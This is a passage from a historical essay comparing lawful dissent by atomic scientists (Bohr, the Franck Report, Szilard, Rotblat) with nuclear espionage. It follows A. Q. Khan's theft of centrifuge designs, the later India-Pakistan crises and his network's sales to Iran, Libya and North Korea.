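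Bohr doubted that the wartime alliance would survive the peace, and he thought bombs would become easier to make. He therefore expected the American lead to be short and an arms race to follow. In *Bohr Letter to UN*, Bohr (1950) quotes his July 1944 memorandum, in which he warned that any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". He saw no protection except international control. Inspectors would need access to every major industrial and military plant, and scientific information would have to circulate freely.

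He knew that Stalin's government would find such openness very hard to accept, so he wanted to move quickly. An approach from an ally during the war might win some trust, but one from a country that already had the bomb would look like "an attempt at coercion". Roosevelt could keep the first conversation brief, share no designs, and ask only how the Soviet government would respond if atomic weapons became possible.

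Nunn May later claimed that he had only wanted Moscow to know about the bomb and take it seriously. Bohr wanted to pass on much the same fact, but he wanted Roosevelt to offer it to Stalin and seek cooperation in return, which a spy could not ask for.

### The Hyde Park memorandum

Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944. The president of the Royal Society had worried that Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" would be too much for a busy prime minister, and it was. Churchill, who was preparing for D-Day, talked about other matters with his science adviser, Lord Cherwell.

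Roosevelt was much warmer when he met Bohr on 26 August. But on 19 September he and Churchill talked at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short memorandum. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb and called for steps to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr "ought to be confined", or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

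They had turned down something Bohr never proposed. Meade (2023), in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, reproduces a 1964 talk in which Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, pointed out that Bohr did not want to tell the world anything yet. Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to speak to Stalin. Roosevelt's science adviser, Vannevar Bush, understood Bohr's view as almost the opposite of what it was. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, took Bohr to favour a peace that Britain and America would maintain by controlling the bomb themselves.

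Bohr had come under suspicion because of two contacts. He had not kept strictly to the rules when he discussed the bomb with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge close to Roosevelt who already knew of the project but had no clearance. He had also received a letter from Peter Kapitsa inviting him to Moscow, and had written a polite refusal with the help of the British Secret Service. Bush and General Groves saw little danger that Bohr would give away the more secret parts of the work, according to Bush's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). They were right about Bohr, but Fuchs had been spying for two years by then, and Hall first met Kurnakov five weeks after the Hyde Park meeting.

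Soviet intelligence approached Bohr in November 1945, when Beria sent the physicist Yakov Terletsky to Copenhagen with 22 questions. Wellerstein (2012), in *What Bohr told Beria*, finds almost nothing in Bohr's answers that the Americans had not already published in the Smyth Report. Terletsky asked exactly how many neutrons a uranium atom releases when it splits, a number that helps to determine how much material a bomb needs. Bohr said it was more than two and that the precise figure did not matter. Wellerstein has no doubt that Bohr knew the figure. Bohr withheld it even though Churchill had treated him as a potential traitor and Washington had ignored his advice. When Terletsky asked about defences against the bomb, Bohr spoke at length about international control.

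### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist in Chicago who had helped start the American project, came closer to Hall's view of the United States. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he recalled that once the German threat ended in 1945, scientists began to fear how Washington might treat other countries. But he also believed that an arms race could lead to preventive war, so he is unlikely to have seen a Soviet bomb as a remedy.

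That spring Szilard took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State and who refused to show it to Truman. In June Szilard joined a committee of seven Chicago scientists under the chemist and physicist James Franck. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the monopoly could last only a few years, because Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts by 1940 and so large a country was unlikely to lack uranium. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The forecast of three or four years was good, although spies helped the Soviet Union meet it.

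The committee thought that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement. It suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. An international board could then ration uranium ore or track every pound mined.

If an agreement looked unlikely, however, the Franck Report recommended postponing even the demonstration, so that the United States could lengthen its lead before an arms race began. Franck and his colleagues feared the race more than the monopoly, whereas someone who leaks to create a balance fears the monopoly more.

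Franck carried the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was away. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History is not certain that Stimson ever saw it. The Science Panel (1945), made up of Oppenheimer and three other senior physicists, answered that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But the panel also wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, and invite their suggestions for cooperation. Stimson's advisory committee on atomic policy accepted this recommendation on 21 June, so something like Bohr's proposal was official advice for about a month. At Potsdam, Truman only made a casual remark to Stalin about a new weapon.

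Szilard tried again with a petition dated 17 July, which 69 colleagues signed with him. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed peace terms and Japan had refused them. It warned that every city would be in danger if rival powers held such weapons without control, but it did not ask Truman to tell Moscow anything. Edward Teller was supposed to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it.

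Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels but did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman ever received it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 because, he said, Germany was not going to build a bomb. He also said that Groves had remarked over dinner that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The remark may have shaken him, but it did not make him resign. The Federation of American Scientists repeats his account of the remark as fact and wrongly writes that he "promptly left".

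Nobody else confirmed the remark, and Rotblat published his account only in 1985, after Groves had died. A general would also have been indiscreet to say this to a foreign scientist while Soviet troops were doing much of the fighting. But Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking over the project he regarded Russia as the enemy, and that he ran the project on that basis. That makes the story believable, though Groves could have distrusted the Soviet Union without thinking the bomb was mainly for use against it.

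Rotblat and Hall were at the same laboratory in the same year, and both saw that the original reason for building the bomb was disappearing. Rotblat agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and his departure did not slow the work. He moved into medical physics. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists could discuss arms control privately. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

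### The plans for international control

Senior American officials already accepted that the monopoly was temporary. Stimson had told Truman so in April 1945, before the first test, in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945). In January 1946 Dean Acheson, then Under-Secretary of State, set up a panel under David Lilienthal, a public administrator, to work out what an international system should control. Oppenheimer was a member, and the panel's conclusions show Bohr's influence on him.

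In the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), commonly called the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the panel proposed an international agency that would take over the dangerous work, such as mining uranium and making fissile material, and leave the rest to individual countries. The covering letter acknowledged that the United States would have to disclose information that was still secret, and the report conceded that this would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly. The spies were also speeding it up, but their leaks did not get inspectors into Soviet plants.

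Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose as his negotiator, took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. It proposed that the United States scrap its bombs only after the agency was working, and that no country could veto punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first. Baruch's timetable would have required it to open its territory and give up its own programme while America was still armed, while the Soviet timetable would have disarmed America before anyone could check for a secret Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the plan came to a vote at the end of the year, which in practice ended its chances.

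Bohr had predicted that a late approach would look like coercion, and this one did. An early approach might also have failed. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, said that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope" that it would have worked.

Espionage had also made Bohr's proposal less useful than he realised. Stalin already knew about the bomb in 1944, so a message from Roosevelt would have shown good faith but told him little. Roosevelt sent no such message, and the spies' reports gave Stalin evidence that his allies were hiding a decisive weapon from him. By 1946 he also had the plutonium design, which gave him less reason to trade his own programme for a place in an international agency. He would probably have refused the inspectors anyway, but the leaks can't have made him more willing to accept them.

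The discovery of the spies also hurt the case for sharing, mostly in Congress, through the Atomic Energy Act. The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada already knew about the Canadian spy ring, as Brown notes, when they signed the November 1945 declaration on scientific exchange, which also called for a UN commission on atomic energy. The Acheson–Lilienthal panel finished its work in March 1946, a month after the public learned of the ring. The dispute with Moscow over inspection and disarmament is enough to explain why Baruch failed.

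### The price of staying within the rules

Bohr lost his access to Roosevelt. Groves was looking for evidence against Szilard while the petition was still circulating, as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows, but he found nothing he could use. The junior signatories had less protection. Most of them left weapons work after the war, either because they could not get a security clearance or because they did not want to continue. Officials also listed the signatories as "Important" or "Not Important". These scientists were penalized for lawful dissent, but less severely than Fuchs and Nunn May, who went to prison for leaking. Hall also leaked secrets, yet he had a long scientific career.

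The spies probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two, while the lawful campaigners' memoranda and petitions changed almost nothing in the 1940s. The campaigners' influence came later and is harder to measure, and it did not stop the arms race. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck Report, helped to found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bohr helped to establish CERN, the European physics laboratory, and to keep it free of military control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks countries' accounts of their nuclear material, a limited version of the bookkeeping that Franck's committee had suggested.

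A defender of the spies could say that scientists tried lawful persuasion and it failed. He could even quote Groves, who wrote in 1961 that the threat of "one-sided atomic war" would pass only once each great power had a full arsenal. The failure of lawful persuasion removes one objection to leaking, which is that lawful routes would have made it unnecessary.

But the spies had not waited for that failure. Fuchs volunteered in 1942, before Bohr had even heard of the project. Nunn May decided early in 1945, before the Franck Report, and Hall is not known to have raised his fears with anyone in authority before he sought out a Soviet official. Szilard, by contrast, kept asking permission even after the war. He sought clearance to send Stalin a private letter about ending the deadlock, because the Logan Act of 1799 restricts private dealings with foreign governments. He could not get it, so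 he published the letter as an article, *To Stalin*.

Leaking would not have achieved what the lawful campaigners wanted, either. Giving Moscow drawings of the plutonium bomb could not have spared Hiroshima, the immediate concern of Szilard's petition, or created the inspections that Bohr and Franck wanted. It helped a second country build the bomb in secret, which was the danger both men had been trying to prevent.

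## A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs taken to Pakistan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist employed in the Netherlands, took European secrets about the gas centrifuge home to his own country, whereas the atomic spies had given the secrets of the countries they worked for to a foreign power. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium for reactors or weapons.

Khan grew up in Bhopal, which became part of India after the 1947 partition, and moved to Pakistan at sixteen. After studying in Berlin, Delft and Leuven, he joined the Amsterdam engineering firm FDO in May 1972. FDO did research for the Dutch partner in URENCO. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had founded this consortium to enrich uranium when the United States had a near-monopoly on the supply.

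A centrifuge spins uranium gas fast enough to separate the lighter uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, from the heavier uranium-238. Reactors run on uranium with 3 or 4 per cent uranium-235, and bomb makers want at least 80 to 90 per cent. The same kind of machine can produce both, and Albright's *Peddling Peril* calls centrifuges one of the cheapest ways to make material for a bomb.

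### How Khan got access

URENCO's rules required the three governments to approve any foreigner who would see its secrets. FDO avoided the need for this approval by telling officials that Khan would need only low-level information, and his supporters added that he wanted to settle in the West. A Dutch security officer cleared him for low-level Dutch material, but not for any British or German material. But Khan was friendly and useful, brought his colleagues presents from Pakistan, and spoke Dutch and German. In 1974 FDO sent him to the enrichment plant at Almelo to help translate German documents. He spent sixteen days in its most sensitive section, according to Rediff's *How Dr Strangelove stole the bomb* (1998).

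India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974. In September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help his country respond. "He seems to be talking sense," Bhutto wrote in the margin. The two men met that December, and early in 1975 Pakistan started a secret centrifuge project. Khan went back to FDO for another year. He took packets of classified drawings home and received visitors from Pakistani embassies there. In the middle of 1975 he asked Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, to come to the house and photograph centrifuge drawings. Veerman told Dutch investigators this a year later, according to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memorandum on how Veerman was treated.

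Khan always denied stealing anything. In an email interview with a Swiss weekly, published in English as Washington Examiner's *Q&A With A.Q. Khan* (2009), he said that Pakistan had ordered only unclassified goods and that the Dutch parliamentary report had never suspected him of wrongdoing. According to Nuclear Monitor (2004), however, the same report concluded in 1980 that Khan had smuggled out blueprints. Pakistan's first two centrifuge models were copies of Dutch and German machines whose designs he had seen.

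### Why the list of suppliers mattered

Pakistan could not have made the centrifuges from drawings alone. Khan said that the country could not produce bicycle chains or ordinary ball bearings, let alone a rotor that could spin at very high speed without breaking. He wrote that building the industry to make the parts would have taken so long that the project "would have been aborted at the very early stages".

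He knew, however, which European firms had already learned to make them. His job at FDO had taken him to several of URENCO's suppliers, and he understood that they would sell to anyone who paid. One of the most difficult components was the bellows, a flexible section that stops a long rotor from breaking as it gains speed, and even very good machinists spoiled many of them. Firms that could make bellows had tacit knowledge that no drawing conveyed, but Pakistan could benefit from it by buying the finished part. Khan still needed the drawings to know exactly what to order.

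Time's *The Islamic Bomb* describes Pakistani buyers using dummy companies and agents to buy the items one at a time. The purchases eventually involved hundreds of companies in twenty or more countries, according to The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb*. Between November 1976 and September 1979, one Dutch firm, VDT, exported 6,200 steel tubes for centrifuges. Slijper (2007), in *Project Butter Factory*, found that the Dutch economics ministry had known about the deal from the start. The state prosecuted VDT, but the court acquitted it because nobody could prove the tubes had been designed specifically for centrifuges.

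Buying abroad also risked discovery, since few customers had any use for such parts. In August 1975 a Pakistani diplomat, posing as an employee of a Belgian nuclear company, asked the manufacturer Emerson about a device that keeps a centrifuge at a precise speed. Emerson was suspicious because another company had developed that type of device specially for URENCO, and Emerson's enquiry reached the Dutch. That autumn a French firm noticed that an order from the Pakistani embassy in Brussels drew on a Dutch centrifuge report.

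### How the Dutch let him go

Veerman had also tried to raise the alarm in 1975, when he twice phoned FDO's parent company anonymously to report a foreign colleague. The ministry's investigators could not establish whether he named Khan. Dutch officials then overheard Khan asking URENCO's suppliers suspicious questions at a nuclear trade fair in Basel.

Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister, decided against arresting Khan straight away. He worried that URENCO's secrets would reach American and Japanese competitors, and later said that he had not been thinking about the spread of nuclear weapons. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work, and the Dutch security service watched him but found no clear evidence of espionage. On 15 December 1975 Khan left for Pakistan with his family, supposedly on holiday, and the following month he resigned by letter. FDO sent him a testimonial wishing him well.

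After Khan left, the Dutch government opened no investigation at the time and did not warn Britain or West Germany, although its treaty with them required it to. Hansard (1980) records that in January 1980 a British member of parliament asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain, and she replied that she had made her concern "very clear" to the Dutch prime minister.

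Lubbers later blamed the CIA, saying it had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone in 1975 and 1986 so that it could follow his contacts. The CIA's station chief in the Netherlands in 1975 told Albright that he had never heard of Khan. The station chief's account of 1975 is more convincing, because senior American officials were stunned to learn of Khan's project in 1978. Lubbers's claim about 1986 is easier to believe, since by then the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

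In November 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. By his account the charge concerned letters he had sent from Pakistan asking former colleagues for secret information, and Veerman had received one in 1977. In 1985 the courts annulled the sentence because it was unclear whether Khan had received the summons. *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an article by the Dutch political party SP, notes that no retrial followed. Khan said the prosecutors gave up because professors had sworn that the information was already public, and because the letters were by then nearly ten years old.

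In September 1976 Veerman gave his company's directors and a security officer a detailed account of his suspicions, and in 1978 he lost his job. The Dutch authority for whistleblowers concluded in 2020 that his dismissal was probably connected with his reports. In the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie* (2022), the minister responsible told parliament that Veerman, who had died the year before, had done his civic duty, and expressed regret that recognition had taken so long.

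### What Khan wanted

Khan's letter to Bhutto is the best evidence of his motive, because he wrote it before he was famous or under suspicion. He asked why so many people had died "at the hands of the Hindus" to create Pakistan, and called for action as "the demand of our security and welfare". The Indian army had defeated Pakistan in two weeks in December 1971, and East Pakistan had become independent as Bangladesh. Three years later India had a nuclear device. Khan gave the same explanation for the rest of his life. After Pakistan's own tests, he told the journalist Imtiaz Gul that Pakistan became serious about the bomb once it saw India's as a threat.

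Some URENCO officials suspected that Pakistani officials had recruited Khan soon after he joined FDO. A Dutch employee who visited suppliers in 1974 found that Khan had already been making enquiries there, perhaps before he wrote to Bhutto. That would mean he started collecting information early, but it would not show that anyone had told him to. Dutch investigators in 1979 thought it unlikely that Pakistan had planted him.

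Writers often illustrate Khan's anger at the West with a letter he sent to the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. Rediff dates it to 1980 and quotes him attacking "the bloody holier than thou attitudes of the Americans and the British", whom he accused of stockpiling warheads while calling Pakistanis devils for starting a modest programme. Rediff is a weak source for the exact words and the date, since it also calls the weekly *Der Spiegel* a daily and wrongly says that Fuchs and Nunn May stole the secrets of the German nuclear programme.

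The sentiment is still authentic, because Khan repeated it in 2009, when he stood by his claim that the world had condemned him for breaking the West's monopoly and said that Pakistan's success had ended Western countries' "ability to blackmail us". Hall had raised the danger of blackmail from the start, whereas Khan's complaints about a Western monopoly date from after newspapers had exposed him. The parts of his earlier letter to Bhutto that Albright quotes are about India. Khan did not invent the anger, though, because he had resented Western coverage of Pakistan since the 1960s.

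Khan wanted a balance of power, but only between Pakistan and India. He would surely not have given Pakistani designs to India if Pakistan had tested first, so he fails the test of whether he would have leaked in the opposite direction. He was a patriot on the weaker side, which spares him the charge of betraying his country that Fuchs and Hall both faced. But he betrayed an employer and a host country that had trusted him and did not threaten Pakistan, whereas Hall at least took the technology from the state whose monopoly he feared.

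### From the theft to the tests

In a television interview reported in Aftergood (2009), *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, Khan said that Pakistan first enriched uranium on 6 April 1978, a little over two years after he left the Netherlands, and reached 90 per cent enrichment by early 1983. He also said that he wrote to the president, General Zia, on 10 December 1984 that Pakistan had a weapon ready and could explode it at a week's notice. Khan had a reputation to protect when he gave the interview. Pakistan did not test until 28 May 1998, more than 22 years after he went home. Much of that delay was political, since Pakistan tested only after India had tested again earlier that month.

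Pakistan's bomb programme was nearly three years old when A. Q. Khan, whom Pakistanis called the father of the bomb, first met Bhutto. Munir Ahmad Khan, who was no relation, had led it since 1972 as head of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. He organised the production of the uranium gas that centrifuges need and set up a team to design a weapon. By the early 1980s the commission's scientists had carried out a cold test, which sets off a bomb's explosives without a nuclear explosion. The engineer Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood headed the centrifuge project before A. Q. Khan did, and physicists such as Ghulam Dastagir Alam worked on the machines.

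China also assisted Pakistan directly, as the physicist Zia Mian mentions in his foreword to Slijper's report. *A letter written by A.Q. Khan to his wife*, dated 2003, describes fifteen years of cooperation in which teams from each country spent weeks in the other.

Khan conceded that what he had learned in Europe concerned enrichment and not the bomb itself. But he also said that in such a programme "the fissile material is the main thing", so his theft probably saved more time than the atomic spies did. Fuchs and Hall gave Moscow a bomb design when its main shortage was plutonium, whereas Khan gave Pakistan a way to make fissile material. Pakistan's other route was plutonium, but France cancelled the sale of an extraction plant in 1978, and the first Pakistani reactor built to make plutonium for weapons did not start until 1998. Without centrifuges, the government would have put more effort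 into that reactor and started it sooner, but it still seems likely that the theft saved several years.

### What parity did in South Asia

Pakistan's progress toward nuclear parity with India brought a threat of preventive war. Morarji Desai, India's prime minister in the late 1970s, said that if he found Pakistan ready to test a bomb he would act at once "to smash it", according to documents published by the National Security Archive. India did not attack, and it had not used its lead after its 1974 test to start another war. It took many years to build an arsenal after that single test, and it did so partly in response to Pakistan's progress. India had therefore made little use of its monopoly by the time Pakistan ended it.

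India and Pakistan fought less than a year after their nuclear tests. In May 1999 India discovered that Pakistani troops had crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied mountain positions above the town of Kargil. Indian forces spent more than two months driving them out, and roughly a thousand people died on both sides combined.

Kargil is the standard example of the stability-instability paradox, because the bomb seems to have prevented a large war but not a small one. A comparison with 1965 supports this view. That year Pakistan also sent fighters into Indian-held Kashmir, and India responded by invading Pakistan near Lahore. In 1999 the Indian government ordered its soldiers and pilots to stay on their own side of the Line of Control. Fear of nuclear war was a good reason for the order, but India also wanted foreign sympathy and was winning without a wider war. The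 1965 war also shows that Pakistan's generals did not need a bomb to gamble on Kashmir, though having one may have made them more confident that India would not hit back elsewhere.

Beiser-McGrath found no wars between nuclear states, but the data do not count Kargil as a war. Adding it would give one war in about 800 pair-years, compared with one in about 7,300 for all other pairs. One case cannot show that nuclear weapons cause war, particularly between two countries that had already fought three times, but the claim of a nuclear peace depends heavily on how scholars classify this one conflict.

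The crises since Kargil have stayed below the level of full-scale war, but India has become readier to strike:

| Crisis | What set it off | India's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | Attack on the Indian parliament | Massed troops on the border for months, then withdrew them |
| 2008 | Attacks in Mumbai that killed more than 160 people | No military strike |
| 2016 | Attack on an army base in Kashmir | Raids just across the Line of Control |
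| 2019 | Bombing that killed 40 paramilitary police in Kashmir | Air strike inside Pakistan proper |
| 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Kashmir | Missile and air strikes on several parts of Pakistan |

Pakistan denied responsibility for these attacks, while India blamed militants it said Pakistan sheltered. In 2019 Pakistan retaliated from the air and shot down an Indian jet. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones and attacked each other's air bases before agreeing to a ceasefire.

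Khan said that the bomb had secured Pakistan's existence, and India has not repeated the war of 1971. But that war grew out of a rebellion in a province cut off from the rest of Pakistan by Indian territory, and Pakistan no longer has such a province to lose. Because both countries have the bomb, their governments have probably stopped fighting sooner than they otherwise would have. The fighting has still reached further into Pakistan, and both sides claimed victory after the ceasefire of 2025, which gives neither much reason to be more careful next time.

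## The Khan network's sales to Iran, North Korea and Libya

Khan had taken centrifuge designs from URENCO to help Pakistan match India. In January 1984, about a year after Pakistan reached 90 per cent enrichment, he offered to sell the technology to Libya. The Libyans declined because they thought they lacked the industry and skilled people to use it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the UN's nuclear inspectors. Iran became his first known customer in 1987, and Libya and North Korea followed.

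### From buying parts to selling them

By the mid-1980s Khan's laboratory was moving from its first centrifuge, the P-1, to the P-2, which spun twice as fast. This left him with P-1 machines and parts Pakistan no longer needed. He also had brokers, front companies and manufacturers who knew how to get such goods across borders. The surplus explains much of what he sold, but probably not why he started selling, since he had made Libya an offer before he had much to spare.

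Hardly anyone supervised Khan. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, a chapter of a 2007 dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), explains that he had import and export privileges that no other Pakistani organisation had, and only the president could question his cargoes. His security staff reported to him, and their job was to protect him from foreign spies. Secret arms shipments were also passing through Pakistan to fighters in Afghanistan, so officials were used to not asking questions. Laufer (2005), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, writes that Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services apparently missed the change because they thought he was buying only for Pakistan.

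The network's sales office was in Dubai, where S. Mohamed Farouq, an Indian-born businessman, ran a computer company with his Sri Lankan nephew, Buhary Syed Ali Tahir. They had sold computers to Khan, and by 1987 they were marketing his centrifuge parts. Engineers and suppliers in Europe who had helped Khan equip Pakistan also took part.

The network later commissioned new parts. In December 2001 Tahir signed a $13 million contract with a Malaysian company, SCOPE, for 25,000 aluminium centrifuge components. The company's representatives later said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. The IAEA lists thirteen countries in connection with making and shipping Libya's equipment, including Switzerland, Turkey, South Africa and Japan. The dossier's editor told the US Congress that the network's activities broke no law in some of the countries it used (Fitzpatrick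 2007, *Nuclear Black Markets*).

### What the three countries bought

Iran first asked Pakistan's government for help. General Zia's aides said he told his nuclear managers to "play around" with the Iranians but give them nothing substantial. Iranian agents then found Khan's partners. At a meeting in Dubai in 1987, the agents received a one-page handwritten price list offering a disassembled P-1 centrifuge, production drawings, plans for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. Iran reportedly paid $3 million for some of these items. It also received information about suppliers, so it could shop for the rest itself.

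The network also gave Iran fifteen pages on turning uranium into metal and casting it into hemispheres, a step in making a bomb's core. Iran said it had not asked for the pages.

In 1993 Tahir offered Iran components for 500 P-1 centrifuges and drawings of the P-2. Iran made an initial payment of $3 million, and Iranian merchant ships collected the first deliveries early in 1994. The parts had already been used in Pakistan. In 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it had made its centrifuges at home, but inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on them, left over from that earlier use. Iran then admitted that the parts were foreign.

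Libya returned to Khan in 1989 and received some drawings and components in January 1991, but a UN embargo interrupted the deal the following year. Much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists later saw some of it and took delivery. In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and parts for another 200. In 2000 it ordered P-2 machines, eventually 10,000, which Laufer estimates would have required about a million parts. It also bought about two tonnes of uranium gas and, in late 2001 or early 2002, documents on designing and building a nuclear weapon. The plans reportedly had margin notes in Chinese, and Khan had obtained plans for a Chinese bomb in the early 1980s. Libya reportedly paid Khan more than $100 million.

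In 1995 Pakistan arranged to buy between 12 and 25 of North Korea's No-dong missiles, which could carry a nuclear weapon deep into India. Khan's laboratory handled the missile work, so he could ship goods to North Korea without attracting attention. Pervez Musharraf, who became army chief in 1998 and later president, wrote in his memoir that Khan supplied nearly two dozen centrifuges, special oils and a flow meter. Khan also arranged coaching that included visits to secret Pakistani plants. A year before the memoir, Musharraf had put the number of centrifuges at "probably a dozen".

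### The BBC China and the confession

US intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000. In October 2003 Western authorities stopped the *BBC China*, a German cargo ship on its way to Libya, and seized components for 1,000 centrifuges. SCOPE had made them in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai. The search missed a container of P-2 parts on the same ship. The container reached Libya the following March, and the Libyans reported it themselves.

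The seizure probably added pressure to the secret talks Libya was already holding with Britain and the United States to end sanctions. Libya renounced its weapons programme on 19 December 2003. Its disarmament then brought the network to public attention, as the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* recounts.

Musharraf removed Khan from his laboratory in 2001, partly because he suspected him of selling nuclear technology. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed in English on Pakistani television. He said he had initiated the transfers himself and called them an "error of judgment". Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards but kept him under house arrest. Three years later Pakistan's military was still the only body allowed to question him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan aided Iran*.

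In May 2008 Khan retracted the confession, telling The Guardian that he had not made it of his own free will and that others had handed him the text. Both statements suited the circumstances, since the confession protected the army and earned him a pardon, while the retraction came as Musharraf was losing power. But the retraction concerns who was responsible, and it doesn't account for the physical evidence. In 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA centrifuge components to test, and the results supported Libya's claim that the traces of enriched uranium on its equipment had come from abroad.

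### Khan's reasons for selling

Pakistani officials who briefed journalists on Khan's confession in 2004 said he had wanted to help other Muslim countries and draw Western attention away from Pakistan. Khan's own complaints about the West's nuclear monopoly suggest another defence, that he was breaking a few powers' hold on a technology everyone had a right to.

By the 1980s several countries had the bomb, including rivals such as the United States, the Soviet Union and China, so no single power had a monopoly. Khan could still object that it was unfair for a small group of states to keep nuclear weapons while telling everyone else to do without. But that unfairness wouldn't show how many more countries should have the bomb, or whether any of them would be safer with it.

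Charging money does not disprove that Khan wanted to end the monopoly, since he had to pay for parts whatever his motive. The poor quality of what he sold is stronger evidence against that motive, because a man determined to end the monopoly would presumably have taken more care that his customers' machines worked. Khan sold Iran used components, some of which broke when the Iranians unpacked and assembled them, and Libyan officials thought his information was not worth what they had paid.

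Khan's offer to Iraq is also hard to explain as a matter of principle. In 1995 UN inspectors found an Iraqi memo from 1990 about a visit by his intermediary, who offered a bomb design and help with enrichment for $5 million in advance and 10 per cent commission on purchases. Iraq had recently fought an eight-year war with Iran, which was already Khan's customer. The Iraqis suspected a trap, and the Gulf War ended the contact.

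Someone who wanted a balance of power might supply both Iran and Iraq, but so might a salesman. The known terms of the offer cover money and delivery and include nothing about keeping the two countries balanced.

A wish to strengthen Muslim states could explain the sales to Iran and Libya and the offer to Iraq. This was a serious idea in Pakistan at the time. General Mirza Aslam Beg, who became army chief in 1988, wanted Islamic countries to form an alliance in "strategic defiance" of the United States. But solidarity is an odd reason to offer a bomb to Iraq so soon after its war with Iran, and it cannot explain the sales to North Korea, a communist state. The missiles Pakistan got from North Korea can explain those sales, but the motive would then be to strengthen Pakistan's own arsenal.

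The plan to draw pressure away from Pakistan could work only if Western governments discovered the buyers' programmes without discovering who had supplied them. But Khan sold copies of Pakistani centrifuges, some carrying traces of enriched uranium from Pakistan, so attention was bound to return to Pakistan once inspectors examined the equipment.

Laufer concludes that Khan appears to have had a financial motive, and profit is the best explanation for his dealings with Iran, Iraq and Libya taken together. Khan may also have believed in Muslim solidarity and resented the West, as he said he did. Those beliefs could have helped him justify the business to himself, but they did not limit whom he sold to.

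### Whether Khan acted alone

Pakistan's government blamed Khan and a few associates for the sales. The IISS dossier rejects both this account and the claim that he was merely a front for the state. Its chapter reposted online as *end of aq network* (2009) finds that he made most of the deals on his own initiative, while leaders variously ignored, tolerated or possibly assisted them. The institute's director, John Chipman, said Khan had been both a government representative and an independent businessman. A columnist in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn called this sort of account a "laughable and self-serving charade".

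The evidence differs by customer, and for Iran it consists largely of what officials said about each other. Robert Oakley, then US ambassador to Pakistan, and Henry Rowen, a senior Pentagon official, both said that Beg threatened to give Iran nuclear technology if Washington cut off arms sales. Beg denied authorising any transfer. Two former Pakistani officials said that Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto refused to approve a deal Beg had started, whereas Beg said the Iranians had approached her. The IISS dossier finds no evidence that anyone gave Khan a clear order to supply Iran, and the sales grew after Beg left office.

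There is a stronger case that officials knew about the sales to North Korea. Pakistani air force planes probably carried some of the centrifuge equipment, and the army would have followed any talks about missiles closely. Many analysts also doubt that Pakistan could have afforded North Korea's missiles. In 1996 its foreign reserves covered only three weeks of imports, so trading centrifuges for them would have been attractive. Robert Nelson, an expert quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*, says that Pakistan traded nuclear technology for missile technology.

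Pakistan says it paid $210 million in cash, which is plausible for a country with a defence budget of about $3 billion a year. But no public evidence has emerged that North Korea paid Khan for the centrifuges. Pakistan's government would have had good reason to publish any such evidence it found, because a payment to Khan would have made the deal look like his private business.

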